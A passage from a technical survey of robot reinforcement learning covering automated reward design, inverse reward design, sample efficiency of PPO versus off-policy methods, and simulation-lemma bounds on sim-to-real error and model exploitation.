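| Simple manipulation with an arm | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Simple bodies that run, swim or reach | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assisting a patient | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Humanoids that walk or crawl | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

These numbers are rough because there were only two raters, both of whom co-wrote the paper. For the assistive tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.00 to 0.76. On the few clips they both rated, the raters agreed well about completion (0.83) and less well about naturalness (0.54).

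The two low correlations have different causes. On the assistive tasks, the raters scored policies higher than the benchmark did because they could see the arm reach the patient and hold a plausible position, but often couldn't see whether the tool touched the right spot. On the humanoid tasks, the raters' scores were lower than the benchmark's. Nine of 67 learned policies earned over 75% of the available reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To check whether the learning algorithm caused this, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped along facing backwards and one that rocked in place. These earned about as much, so the problem was the benchmark's reward.

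Unnatural movement isn't always harmful, and a delivery robot with an ugly gait may be acceptable. A more serious case was a simulated robot arm that had to scratch a patient's itch. It scored well on the benchmark's standard reward while at one point pressing on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The standard reward includes terms for contact force, but they evidently penalized the policy too little. The same benchmark has a separate reward for the patient's preferences, on which the policy scored poorly. A measure that would have exposed the problem therefore already existed, but a high score on the standard reward didn't guarantee a good score on it.

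A vision-language model is unlikely to catch this. In the BIRD experiments, it received 20 frames from each recorded attempt, or one every 50 steps in the 1,000-step assistive tasks, and camera images don't show force. The model also scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, which the researchers discovered only by looking at the clips themselves. They recommend giving the model measurements, such as speed, whenever the task depends on something hard to see. The same advice would apply to learned success detectors on real robots.

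For high-scoring policies, the model's completion ratings differed from the benchmark score by an average of about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* concludes that the model is least reliable at telling a good policy from a very good one. This would limit methods such as RDA, which rely on the model to choose between policies. But the benchmark score can be wrong, as it was for the humanoids, so some of the difference may come from policies that the model correctly rated lower than the benchmark did.

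### How much practice a reward search needs

A person who edits a reward by hand trains one policy for each version. An automated search trains many policies in every round, most of them only to help find the best reward. For example, a search with five rounds of ten candidates, each trained for a million steps, would take 50 million steps. A real robot that makes 50 decisions per second would need about 11.6 days without a break, compared with 5.6 hours for a single policy.

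The searches in the BIRD comparison trained 40 policies instead of 50, so one search would take a real robot 9.3 days for most tasks. On the assistive tasks, each policy trained for 20 million steps. At the same rate, one search would take 185 days, and for much of that time the robot would be learning from a bad reward while working with a patient.

Automating the reward therefore makes it harder to do without a simulator. It also adds a round of selection on top of the search inside each training run, which creates another chance to pick a policy that exploits a simulator error. If one policy in a hundred does this, as in the earlier example, the best of 40 random policies would be an exploit about 33% of the time. The robot that dragged its hip had the higher simulated speed because of this kind of exploit.

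### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that a designer writes a reward that works in the environment they have in mind. Outside that environment, the reward may mean very little.

Suppose the tray robot's designer considered only tiles and carpet, and wrote a reward of −1 point per metre on tiles and −2 on carpet. A waiter then spills a bucket of water. The direct route to the table now crosses 4 metres of wet floor, while a detour takes 10 metres on dry tiles. The reward has no term for wet floor, so the robot loses no points for crossing it. A robot that optimises the reward as written therefore drives through the puddle.

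With inverse reward design, the robot considers other rewards that the designer might have meant. Three of these might agree about tiles and carpet but give wet floor 0, −1 or −5 points per metre. The restaurant in training was dry, so all three would have led to the same behaviour there. The designer had no reason to notice the difference, and the robot can't tell from the written reward which one the designer meant.

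| True value of wet floor, per metre | Through the puddle | Around it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −10 |
| −1 | −4 | −10 |
| −5 | −20 | −10 |

If the robot averages over the three possibilities, it expects to lose 8 points by driving through the puddle and 10 by taking the detour, so it still drives through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that averaging discards the robot's uncertainty about the reward. They have it choose the route with the best worst case instead. The robot could lose 20 points in the puddle but at most 10 on the detour, so it goes around.

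The general method uses a probability model of the designer:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the expected true return of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training surroundings, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The designer is most likely to write a reward that leads to good behaviour in training. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the written one. If the training surroundings contain no wet floor, the value that the true reward assigns to wet floor has no effect on V for any reward the designer could have written, so the written reward doesn't change the robot's beliefs about wet floor.

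Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world where the designer knew about dirt, grass and a target but had not considered lava. Lava covered 5% of the test maps. In the harder versions, the robot had no category for lava and saw only 50 numbers describing each cell. Their method still reduced how often the robot drove into lava, but it worked less well when the written reward relied on a classifier trained on the three known terrains. No weighted sum of the 50 numbers exactly reproduces such a classifier, so the method had to find a reward that roughly matched the behaviour and also estimate how uncertain that reward was.

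A cautious robot of this kind also avoids new things that are good or harmless. If the restaurant lays a non-slip mat, the robot may go around that too, and if every route crosses something new, it may not leave the kitchen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the robot will need to ask the designer questions. Their version also works only if the reward is a weighted sum and the robot considers the true reward, or something close to it, as a possibility.

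Inverse reward design also assumes that the written reward is at least roughly right in the environment where the designer tested it. In the grid-world study of human designers, this held for 25 of the 30 rewards in the easy layouts. The method could help those designers whose rewards then failed in a harder layout, but it would do little for the five whose rewards were already wrong in the easy layouts.

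### Asking the designer before deployment

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the robot asks the designer questions during development. The designer writes a reward for a few scenes, and the robot searches a large collection of simulated scenes for one where a revised reward would give it the most information. The designer edits the reward until the robot behaves well in that scene too, and the process repeats.

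The robot measures how much it could learn from a question by how much it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty. With three equally likely values for wet floor, its uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Asking about a dry room would teach it nothing, because all three values lead to the same route. Showing the designer the puddle would teach it more. If the designer wants the robot to go around, only −5 remains. If the designer is happy for it to drive through, two values remain, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The second answer has a probability of two thirds, so the expected uncertainty afterwards is 0.67 bits. The question therefore reduces uncertainty by about 0.92 bits on average, assuming the designer makes no mistake.

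He and Dragan tried this on a simplified driving task in which a car had to merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and traffic cones. They compared the scenes their method chose with random scenes and with the most crowded ones. Fourteen robotics experts, all from the researchers' institution, wrote rewards over four rounds. When tested in new scenes, the rewards written using the method's scenes led to the fewest violations, such as collisions, stopping or leaving the road.

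Crowded scenes were often less useful because earlier versions of the reward had already dealt with them. One revealing scene was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the robot's car crashed. In others, the car narrowly missed an obstacle, which an automatic collision count would have recorded as a success.

The method can only propose what the simulator can produce. If the simulator doesn't include spills, the robot will never ask about them and will first encounter one after deployment. Inverse reward design would at least make the robot hesitate at the spill, so the two methods complement each other.

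Neither combines easily with reinforcement learning. To work out what a reward implies, the robot has to find the best behaviour under it, and He and Dragan's method has to do this for every possible reward in every candidate scene. With 100 rewards and 100 scenes, that is 10,000 problems. Their experiment could solve them in batches because it used a simple, known model of a car. If each problem took a training run of a million steps at 50 steps per second, the total would be more than six years of practice. He and Dragan left open how to combine their method with reinforcement learning efficiently.

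Later work has kept parts of the idea. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* also treats the designer's reward as a flawed starting point and looks for a few corrections. REvolve and Text2Reward, two of the 14 methods in BIRD, can use people's reactions to videos of the robot. But none of the 14 has the deployed robot keep a range of possible true rewards and act cautiously where they differ. They look for a reward that scores better, and the robot then treats that reward as correct.

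### What still needs a person

Language models have made rewards cheap to write. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026), a paper about coordinating several robots or programs, puts the price of a call to GPT-4 at 1 to 10 cents. Eighty separate calls, enough for one run of Eureka, would cost at most 8 dollars, far less than days of an engineer's time. The training costs more, but it runs without supervision.

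The remaining work is harder to delegate. A person still has to describe the task, supply or approve the measure that ranks the policies, think of the safety instructions, and decide whether the result is what people wanted. If the measure is wrong, a more capable search will more quickly find policies that exploit its flaws.

*The End of Reward Engineering* warns that language models can write plausible rewards that encourage dangerous behaviour. It lists four safeguards: having a second model or a formal verifier review the code, restricting rewards to safe templates, testing extensively in simulation, and requiring a person to approve changes to safety-critical systems. The paper does not test these safeguards, but the failures of the automated methods suggest what each could do. A careful reviewer would probably have noticed that Eureka's speed penalty shrank as speed increased. A safe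 template could have required a firm limit on contact force, if its author had thought to include one. The robot that dragged its hip would have passed a simulated test that measured only speed, but anyone watching would have seen the problem.

The two people who rated the assistive robots often couldn't tell from the video whether the tool was touching its target, let alone how hard it was pressing. Whoever approves such a policy therefore needs a record of the contact forces as well as the video, and a simulator can produce that record with almost no extra work.

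## Why learning takes so many attempts

A robot that earns reward only for success has to succeed by accident before it can learn anything. How long this takes depends mostly on how many things have to go right in a row.

### The arithmetic of rare success

Suppose a task consists of 20 choices between two options, and the robot earns a point only if it gets all 20 right. A robot that chooses at random succeeds with probability 1/2²⁰, or about once in a million attempts. At 10 seconds each, a million attempts take one robot about 116 days without a break. A simulator that runs 4,096 copies of the robot at normal speed finishes them in about 41 minutes.

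Each extra choice doubles the number of attempts needed, so running copies in parallel helps less than it seems to. In about the same 41 minutes, a single robot could expect to solve a task with 8 choices, and 4,096 robots could expect to solve one with only 20. The same simulator would need about a month for 30 choices and 85 years for 40.

A hint can save far more attempts. If the designer adds a point for getting the first ten choices right, the robot needs about 1,000 attempts to find the first half and, once it can repeat that, about 1,000 more to find the second. With a point for every correct choice, it would fail at most 20 times, because each failure would show where the first mistake was. But if the designer is wrong about choice 12 and gives the point for the wrong option, the robot soon learns to take that option every time and may never reach the success that would correct it.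 Reward shaping and simulator dependence are therefore connected, because shaping the reward reduces the number of attempts, and so the amount of simulation needed, but may teach the robot something other than the intended task.

Starting with some skill helps a robot for the same reason a hint does. A robot that already makes each of 20 choices correctly 90% of the time gets all 20 right in about one attempt in eight. This is why Levine's plan of imitation followed by practice can work with a sparse reward.

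Real tasks are easier than this example because many slightly different movements will get a tray to a table. The difficulty also depends on how the robot explores. Independent random commands tend to cancel out, so Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *FlashSAC*, hold each random disturbance for a few steps, or occasionally for many. Without this, their simulated robots learned more slowly and reached lower final scores.

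### What an attempt on a real robot costs

The 116 days cover only the time the robot spends moving. After every episode, As and colleagues reset their robots by hand, and they leave learning without such resets to future research. If each reset takes 20 seconds, a million attempts and their resets take more than 1,000 eight-hour working days, and someone has to be present throughout.

The robot also wears out. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) at OpenAI taught a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to a requested orientation. They trained the policies entirely in simulation and used the real hand only for tests, typically ten trials per policy. They still describe broken hardware as one of their main challenges. The joint that tips the wrist up and down broke most often, probably because it carries the largest load. Repairs took time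 and often changed the hand slightly, so the team could not test all its policies under the same conditions. A policy trained on the real hand would have a similar problem, because data collected before a repair would come from a slightly different hand.

A year later, OpenAI used the same type of hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube, again after training only in simulation. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) reports that a wider pulley made the wrist tendon last more than three times as long, and better tensioners made the finger tendons last five to ten times as long. The team also manually adjusted the motors' force limits to be just high enough for the hand to reach its commanded positions.

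Finally, the erratic movements of an untrained policy can cause damage. In the 20-choice task, nearly all of the million attempts fail. If one failure in a thousand breaks something, the robot needs about 1,000 repairs before its first success. Buying more robots would shorten the wait but not reduce the number of repairs, and each robot would need its own supervision and resets.

### Discarding experience and reusing it

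The number of attempts also depends on how the algorithm uses the experience it collects. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) has for years been the standard algorithm for training robots in simulation. It collects a batch of experience with the current policy, uses it for a few updates, then discards it and collects another. Algorithms that work this way are called *on-policy*.

PPO discards data because it measures how much better an action turned out than the current policy's average. Once the policy has changed, the old records describe the average of a different policy. The algorithm could correct for this by giving more weight to actions that the new policy would choose more often, but this works badly for a robot with many joints. Suppose a humanoid has 29 joints and the new policy is 10% more likely to choose the recorded command for each of them. The record then gets a weight of 1.1²⁹,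 or about 16. If the new policy is 10% less likely to choose each command, the weight is about 0.05. With weights this uneven, a few records would dominate the calculation.

*Off-policy* algorithms avoid this by learning a Q-value for each action. The algorithm compares its estimate for a recorded action with

r + γQ(s′, a′)

The reward r and the next state s′ come from the record, but the next action a′ comes from the current policy. The record only has to supply what happened after the robot took an action in some state, which doesn't depend on which policy chose the action. Reusing old data in this way often reduces the experience needed by a factor of ten, according to As and colleagues.

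FlashSAC benefits from the variety of its stored records as well as from reusing them. With about a thousand simulated robots running in parallel, it performs two updates for every 1,024 new records and draws 2,048 stored records for each update, so it uses each record about four times on average. PPO can use each record as many times before it discards a batch, but FlashSAC's store holds up to 10 million records from many earlier policies. Kim and colleagues compared a million stored records from a simulated hand with a million fresh ones from its final policy, and the stored records covered a much wider range of situations. When experience is scarce, FlashSAC reuses it far more heavily, drawing 512 stored records for every new one in its settings for a single simulated robot.

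On tasks with few joints, FlashSAC did only slightly better than PPO. On humanoids and robot hands it did clearly better, with 50 million steps of experience against PPO's 200 million. At 50 decisions a second, that is 12 days of practice instead of 46. The advantage carried over to a real Unitree G1, a humanoid common in research. Stable walking on flat ground took about 20 minutes of training in simulation with FlashSAC and about three hours with PPO. Climbing 15-centimetre stairs took about 4 hours with FlashSAC and nearly 20 with PPO.

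Off-policy learning can be unstable, which helps explain why PPO remained the default. An off-policy algorithm corrects its value estimates using its other estimates, so errors can build up until training collapses. Much of FlashSAC's design consists of limits that keep the network's internal numbers from growing.

A *world model* extends reuse further. *SuperMimic* (Liao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) trains a network on simulator records to predict the robot's next state, and the policy then practises in this network for 32 imagined steps at a time. PPO has to try random variations to find out which actions work better, but a world model lets the computer calculate how a small change in each action would affect the reward. When both methods were used inside the same world model, the calculation matched PPO's best result with about 64 times fewer imagined steps.

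### From a hundred simulated years to under a minute

OpenAI's hand needed about three years of simulated experience to learn to turn the block in a simulator with fixed physics. To work on the real hand, the policy had to be trained with randomised physics, and reaching the same performance then took about 100 simulated years, or 38 billion decisions at roughly 12 a second. A cluster of 384 machines produced about two simulated years per hour, so the two training runs lasted about 1.5 hours and 50 hours.

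Training time next fell sharply with simulators that run thousands of robots side by side on a GPU. Seo and colleagues say these simulators cut training from hours to minutes on many tasks, and cite Rudin and colleagues' work on legged robots, *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Training times then rose back to several hours for humanoids, because they have more joints and engineers trained them with more randomisation.

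Training times for humanoids have fallen again since late 2025. *SONIC* (2025), a policy that copies recorded human movements, took a week to train on 128 GPUs. In *XMimic and XSoma*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) took less than a minute to train a simulated humanoid to walk over rough ground.

| Task | Source | Computers | Training time | Tested on a real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a block in a hand | Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018 | 6,144 processor cores, 8 GPUs | 50 hours | Yes |
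| Copying human movements | *SONIC*, 2025 | 128 GPUs | 7 days | Yes |
| Walking on rough ground | Seo and colleagues, 2025 | 1 GPU | 15 minutes | Yes |
| Climbing stairs | Kim and colleagues, 2026 | 1 GPU | 4 hours | Yes |
| Copying human movements | Liao and colleagues, 2026 | 1 GPU | 3 hours | Yes |
| Walking on rough ground | Bohlinger and Peters, 2026 | 4 GPUs | 46 seconds | No |

The closest comparison is between SONIC and SuperMimic, the two systems that copy human movements. SONIC used about 21,000 GPU-hours, about 7,200 times as many as the three SuperMimic needed to pass its score. Some of this gap may be due to SuperMimic's different type of GPU, which is at most 5.5 times as fast, and its set of recordings, which was 2.3 times smaller. Dividing by both still leaves a factor of more than 500. SuperMimic also failed on 25 of 129,514 test movements, compared with 179 for SONIC. Other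 teams have used similar amounts of computing to SONIC. According to *QTOP* (2026), Humanoid-GPT used three quarters of its 15,000 GPU-hours to train 384 separate policies, which its developers then merged into one.

The 46-second result leaves out start-up and compilation, which take between 20 seconds and about 3 minutes. The method, XSoma, needed only an eighth as many simulator steps as the one Seo and colleagues used, but it compensates with imagined practice in a world model, which can play out the robots' movements about 65 times faster than the simulator. So the robot still practises a great deal, mostly in a network that learned its physics from a simulator, which itself only approximates the real world.

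Camera-based robot arms are now quick to train too. *Squint* (2026) reports policies for a small arm that are ready for real use after less than 15 minutes of training on one GPU.

None of these humanoids learned from a plain success signal. Liao and colleagues attribute their stable training to the reward that copying a movement provides at every step. The walking reward in XSoma has separate terms for speed, gait and staying upright. Its weights were chosen for off-policy training and count staying upright ten times as much as the PPO weights do. These results show that learning from dense, carefully weighted rewards now takes very little compute, but they give little indication of how many attempts a robot would need with a sparse reward.

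### How much a good hint can save

In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) worked out how much a hint can reduce the number of attempts. Random exploration can take exponentially many attempts, as in the 20-choice task. Better methods keep track of what they have tried and favour the unfamiliar, so the number of attempts grows only polynomially with the number of states. In the worst case, though, they still have to visit every state. A hint can save attempts by showing which states are not worth visiting.

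The hint in their analysis is an estimate Ṽ(s) of the best return available from state s, written V*(s). It may be too low, but by no more than a factor β:

Ṽ(s) ≤ V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s)

The robot can therefore gain at most βṼ(s) from state s. Suppose the tray robot starts in the middle of a passage, with the dining room on the right and a storeroom on the left. Going right is worth 8 points, and the hint gives the storeroom a value of 4. If β is 1.5, the storeroom is worth at most 6 points, so the robot can soon stop exploring it and every room behind it. If β is 2.5, the storeroom could be worth up to 10 points, so the robot has to search there too.

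The algorithm adds a bonus to actions it has rarely tried, with a larger bonus where the hint is higher, and caps value estimates at the ceiling. The bonus shrinks as the robot gains experience, so the hint affects where the robot explores without changing what it is trying to achieve. The method depends on a correct ceiling. If the hint undervalues the right route by more than β, the algorithm can rule out the goal.

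The theorem limits the *regret*, which is the total return the robot loses over T attempts compared with the best policy. Leaving out logarithms and smaller terms, the limit is proportional to

H × βṼ_max × √(S_left × A × T)

Here H is the number of steps in an attempt, Ṽ_max is the largest value in the hint, S_left is the number of states the hint cannot rule out, and A is the number of actions. Dividing by T, the number of attempts, gives the average loss per attempt. The T needed to bring this average down to a chosen level is proportional to S_left and to the square of βṼ_max. A hint that rules out half the states therefore halves the number of attempts in the guarantee. Without a hint, a second factor of H would replace βṼ_max, so a hint with βṼ_max equal to H/2 cuts the number by a further factor of four.

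Gupta and colleagues tested the algorithm in small mazes. It saved the most attempts when the robot started in the middle of a long corridor with the goal on one side, because the hint ruled out the other side. It saved much less in a single winding corridor, where there was little to rule out. Very inaccurate hints slowed learning in the corridors.

They made these hints by distorting the true values, which a robot designer doesn't have, and the mazes had few enough states to count. So the theory explains how hints save attempts, but not how many they would save for a walking robot. Gupta and colleagues also note that practitioners rarely use even the potential-based form, and usually add hints to the reward in ways that can bias the result.

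### When a simple reward does better

If simulation is plentiful, a designer may be able to leave out most of the hints in the reward. The best evidence comes from driving experiments by Jaeger and colleagues, where Roach's detailed reward worked better with small batches and the simpler CaRL reward worked better with larger ones.

They suggest that the detailed reward creates traps, such as the one that left cars standing still. Updates from small batches are noisy, which may help the policy escape such a trap. Larger batches average out the noise and can leave the policy stuck. Running more simulators at once normally means larger batches, so it is hard to benefit from extra simulators when the reward fails with large batches.

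With the simple reward, the cars scored 31 out of 100 after 10 million steps in batches of 1,024, and 64 after 300 million steps in batches of 16,384. The larger run took a week on eight GPUs in simulation. At ten decisions a second, a real car would need almost a year of continuous driving to collect that much experience. The standard version of the benchmark could take 60 seconds to reset, so the team first had to build a faster version for training.

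These results are good evidence that a simple reward can benefit from larger-scale training, but weaker evidence that detailed rewards cannot. With each reward at its better batch size, the simple one led by only four points, 38 to 34, and scores varied by several points between training runs. The comparison between 10 million and 300 million steps covered only the simple reward and changed the batch size as well as the amount of experience. A planner with hand-written rules still scored 73, although it had advance information about the test situations that no real car would have.

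The CaRL reward is also far from sparse, because the car receives it for every bit of progress along the route. If the car were rewarded only for arriving, rewards would be rare and learning would take many more attempts. The team still had to add to this reward when they moved to a second simulator, nuPlan, where every run lasts 15 seconds. A car that finished the route early could gain no further reward, and nothing discouraged it from crashing in the remaining time, so they added a small bonus for every moment without a crash.

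Jaeger and colleagues trained with PPO, which adds up the rewards the car collected over many steps. They suspect that off-policy algorithms, which learn from one-step predictions, would have more trouble learning from a reward that gives so little guidance at each step, though they did not test this. If they are right, the algorithms that need the fewest attempts may also depend most on shaping.

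## How accurate a simulator has to be

Even the methods that learn fastest train mostly in a simulator, and no simulator is perfectly accurate. Inaccuracies matter more in longer tasks, because errors that are negligible over one step can add up over several hundred.

### From one step to a whole task

Suppose at every step the tray robot's simulator puts 99% of the probability on the right next states and 1% on the wrong ones. After ten seconds (100 steps), the probabilities in the simulator and the restaurant may overlap by as little as 37%, and after a 300-step delivery by as little as 5%. These are worst-case figures because a wrong step in the simulator can still lead back to the right place.

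The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, converts an error per step into an error in the return. For rewards between 0 and 1, Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, write it as

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T/(2(1−γ)²)

- V(s) is the return that a policy can expect from state s in the real world. V̂(s) is the return that the same policy can expect from the same state in the simulator.
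- ε_R is the largest error in the expected reward for one step.
- ε_T is the largest error in the probabilities of the next state. For a given state, it adds up the differences between the real and simulated probabilities of every possible next state, ignoring their signs. A simulator that misplaces 1% of the probability has an ε_T of 0.02, because that 1% is missing in one place and surplus in another.
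- γ is the discount factor, so 1/(1−γ) is the effective horizon.

The second term contains the square of the effective horizon. At each step, the simulator puts a share ε_T/2 of the probability on the wrong next states, and the robot can then lose all the points it would have collected from then on, up to 1/(1−γ). This can happen at roughly 1/(1−γ) steps. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this squared growth a major issue for learned simulators.

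Lobel and Parr point out that the lemma overcounts, because it lets another 1% go astray at every step for ever, when there is only 100% to lose. They instead track how much of the probability still overlaps, which after t steps is at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ. This gives a tighter limit:

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

With γ = 0.99, the largest possible return is 100 points. If the simulator has the reward exactly right, the two formulas give these limits on the error:

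| Probability misplaced per step | Original lemma | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 99 | 50 |
| 5% | 495 | 83 |

No formula based on the same quantities can give a tighter limit, because a simple pair of worlds reaches it. In the simulator, the robot earns 1 point per step forever. In reality, every step also has a 1% chance of an accident, after which the robot earns nothing. The return is 100 points in the simulator and about 50 in reality. Omitting a rare accident from the simulator can therefore distort the return as much as any simulator error of the same size.

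For safety, the direction of the simulator's error also matters. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) applies the lemma to a safety cost and finds that the reality gap increases the amount of data needed only when the simulator underestimates that cost. A simulator that overestimates it may make the robot too cautious, but it doesn't make unsafe behavior look safe.

The lemma applies to a single policy, but training compares many. Lobel and Parr show that the best policy in the simulator can be worse than the truly best policy by at most twice the lemma's limit, because the simulator may overestimate the first and underestimate the second.

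### Two policies in the wrong order

*Model exploitation* concerns the order of the policies instead of the size of the error. Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π in reality and Ĵ(π) its expected return in the simulator. By the definition in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, the simulator is exploitable if there are two policies A and B with

Ĵ(A) > Ĵ(B) and J(A) < J(B)

Policy A looks better than another policy in training but performs worse in use. This fits Skalse and colleagues' definition of a hackable reward, with simulated and real physics in place of the two rewards.

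The main theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions. Like the theorem about hackable rewards, it assumes a set of policies that allows small adjustments in every direction. On such a set, an imperfect simulator is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies correctly, or either the simulator or reality gives every policy the same return. As with rewards, considering only good policies doesn't rule out exploitation.

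The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the policy raises the return fastest, and it can differ between the simulator and reality. Suppose the tray robot's policy has two settings, its speed and the distance it keeps from people. In the simulator, one notch more speed adds 2 points to the return and one notch more distance adds 1. In reality, speed adds 1 point and distance adds 2. Either change alone raises the return in both. But if the robot drives one notch faster and one notch closer to people, it gains a point in the simulator (2 − 1) and loses a point in reality (1 − 2). Whenever the two gradients point in different directions, some small change raises the return in the simulator and lowers it in reality.

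This can be avoided only if the gradients point the same way at every policy, and the paper proves that the two rankings are then identical. This is harder to prove than the corresponding result for rewards because changing the physics also changes the visit counts, so the comparison with tilted roofs no longer works. The proof relies instead on the return being a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's probabilities, so agreement on a small patch of policies extends to all of them.

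A finite list of policies is guaranteed to have some safe simplified reward, but there is no equivalent guarantee for simulators. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because in the paper's counterexample every possible simulator ranks the task's three policies correctly, so no imperfect ranking exists. It is still unknown whether some simple condition rules out exploitation on a finite list.

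### Why exploitation is a kind of reward hacking

Every case of model exploitation can be rewritten as a case of reward hacking. Suppose policy A earns a higher return than policy B in the simulator but a lower one in reality. We can keep the real physics and define a new reward for each state-action pair as the number of times A visits it in reality minus the number of times B does, with later visits discounted. Under this reward, A's return exceeds B's by the sum of the squares of these differences, which is always positive. The new reward therefore ranks A above B in the real world, which is the same mistake the simulator produced with the original reward.

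The reverse fails because some rewards do not depend on physics. Suppose the robot has a green lamp and a blue lamp. The owner wants the blue one lit at every step, but the designer's reward gives 1 point per step for lighting the green one. The written reward is hackable, since it ranks "always green" above "always blue". No fault in a simulator could cause this mistake, because the points depend only on which lamp the robot switches on, not on what happens afterwards.

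In practice, a designer cannot use this connection to repair a simulator by editing the reward. The designer must already have found the fault, because the invented reward depends on knowing which two policies the simulator fails to distinguish.

### The safe horizon

A simulator that misranks two almost equally good policies does little harm. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore also defines a simulator as *ε-exploitable* if policy A beats policy B by more than ε points in the simulator and loses to it by more than ε points in reality. ε is the size of the mistake the designer is willing to accept. δ is the largest share of probability that the simulator misplaces in any one step, and it equals half of ε_T.

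For rewards between 0 and 1 per step, no mistake larger than ε is possible as long as the effective horizon is at most

H = [(1+ε) + √((1−ε)² + 4ε/δ)]/2

With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the square root is √400 = 20, so H = (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps. A robot that makes 50 decisions a second takes 0.22 seconds to complete them. With δ = 0.0001, the square root is 200 and H is 101 steps, or about 2 seconds. A simulator that is a hundred times more accurate thus extends the safe horizon only about ninefold, because H is roughly √(ε/δ).

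This growth is slow partly because ε stays fixed at one point, which is 9% of the largest possible return over 11 steps but only 1% over 101 steps. If the designer instead accepts mistakes of up to 10% of the largest possible return, the same limit gives 12 steps for δ = 0.01 and about 1,100 steps, or 22 seconds, for δ = 0.0001.

The tolerance also has to suit the size of the reward. The tray robot earns a single point for a delivery, so with ε = 1 the simulator could be wrong about everything and still be within tolerance. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.999, the formula requires a δ of about one in ten million. This is much stricter than the task needs, because the theorem also covers robots that earn a point at every step. If an episode lasts at most 600 steps and earns at most 1 point, the simulated and real episodes only have to match for 600 steps with a probability of 90%, so a δ of about one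 in 6,000 is enough.

A more serious problem for roboticists is that δ doesn't measure how far apart two simulators' predictions are. Suppose two deterministic simulators predict positions for the robot's next state that differ by a thousandth of a millimetre. They have no next state in common, so δ is 1, its largest possible value, and H shrinks to 1 + ε, or two steps. By this measure, a physics engine that computes in steps of 1 millisecond is as different as possible from the same engine with steps of 2 milliseconds.

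Noise in the robot's movements helps, because the predictions then overlap. If the robot's position in both worlds varies along a line with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, and the two averages are a tenth of a millimetre apart, δ is only about 0.004. Even so, the safe horizon for ε = 1 is 17 steps, about a third of a second. The theorem is correct about the worst case, but it is of very little use for judging whether an ordinary physics engine is good enough.

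### Measuring how far off a prediction is

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, use the *Wasserstein distance* instead. This is the smallest average distance over which probability has to move to turn one prediction into the other. For two exact predictions a millimetre apart, it is a millimetre. If Δ is the largest such error in one step, then for a fixed sequence of actions

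error after n steps ≤ Δ × (1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹)

K is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two nearby states. The formula allows the smaller of two values, one for the simulator and one for reality. For a robot with a fixed policy, the error in the return is then at most

γK_RΔ/((1−γ)(1−γK))

where K_R is the most that the reward can change per unit of distance. This needs γK to be less than 1.

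For example, take an error of 1 millimetre per step, 50 steps a second, γ = 0.99 and a reward that changes by at most 1 point per metre:

| K | Position error after 2 seconds | Error in the return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | at most 2 cm | at most 1.7 points |
| 1 | at most 10 cm | at most 9.9 points |
| 1.05 | at most 2.6 m | no limit |

K is below 1 when the system damps out disturbances, as when a controller keeps pulling an arm back to its target. It is above 1 when small differences grow, as when a robot loses its balance. Contact can make K enormous. For example, a glass that stops a millimetre from the edge of a tray would fall if it slid 2 millimetres further. The penalty for breaking the glass also makes the reward drop abruptly, so K_R has no finite value there. Distance-based limits therefore work well for smooth movement but badly for falls, drops and collisions, which matter most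 for safety.

Later work uses the same approach and has the same difficulty. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) includes a version for deterministic movement that needs only the ordinary distance between the predicted and real next states. *IDEA* (2026) uses a feedback controller to keep that distance small, but its proof assumes that nearby states always have similar values. *PolySim* (2025) trains humanoids in several simulators and proves that the mixture has a smaller reality gap than any one of them, assuming that reality is closer to some blend of the simulators than to any single one.

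*SPiDR* (2025) estimates how far simulation is from reality by measuring how much a set of randomised simulators disagree. A designer can do this before the robot moves. However, the formula also contains a term for mismatch that can't be reduced, and the designer can't find the size of that term by comparing the simulators. For example, if the diners step aside in every simulator, the simulators will agree about the diners even if real diners don't step aside.

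### Faults that policies have found

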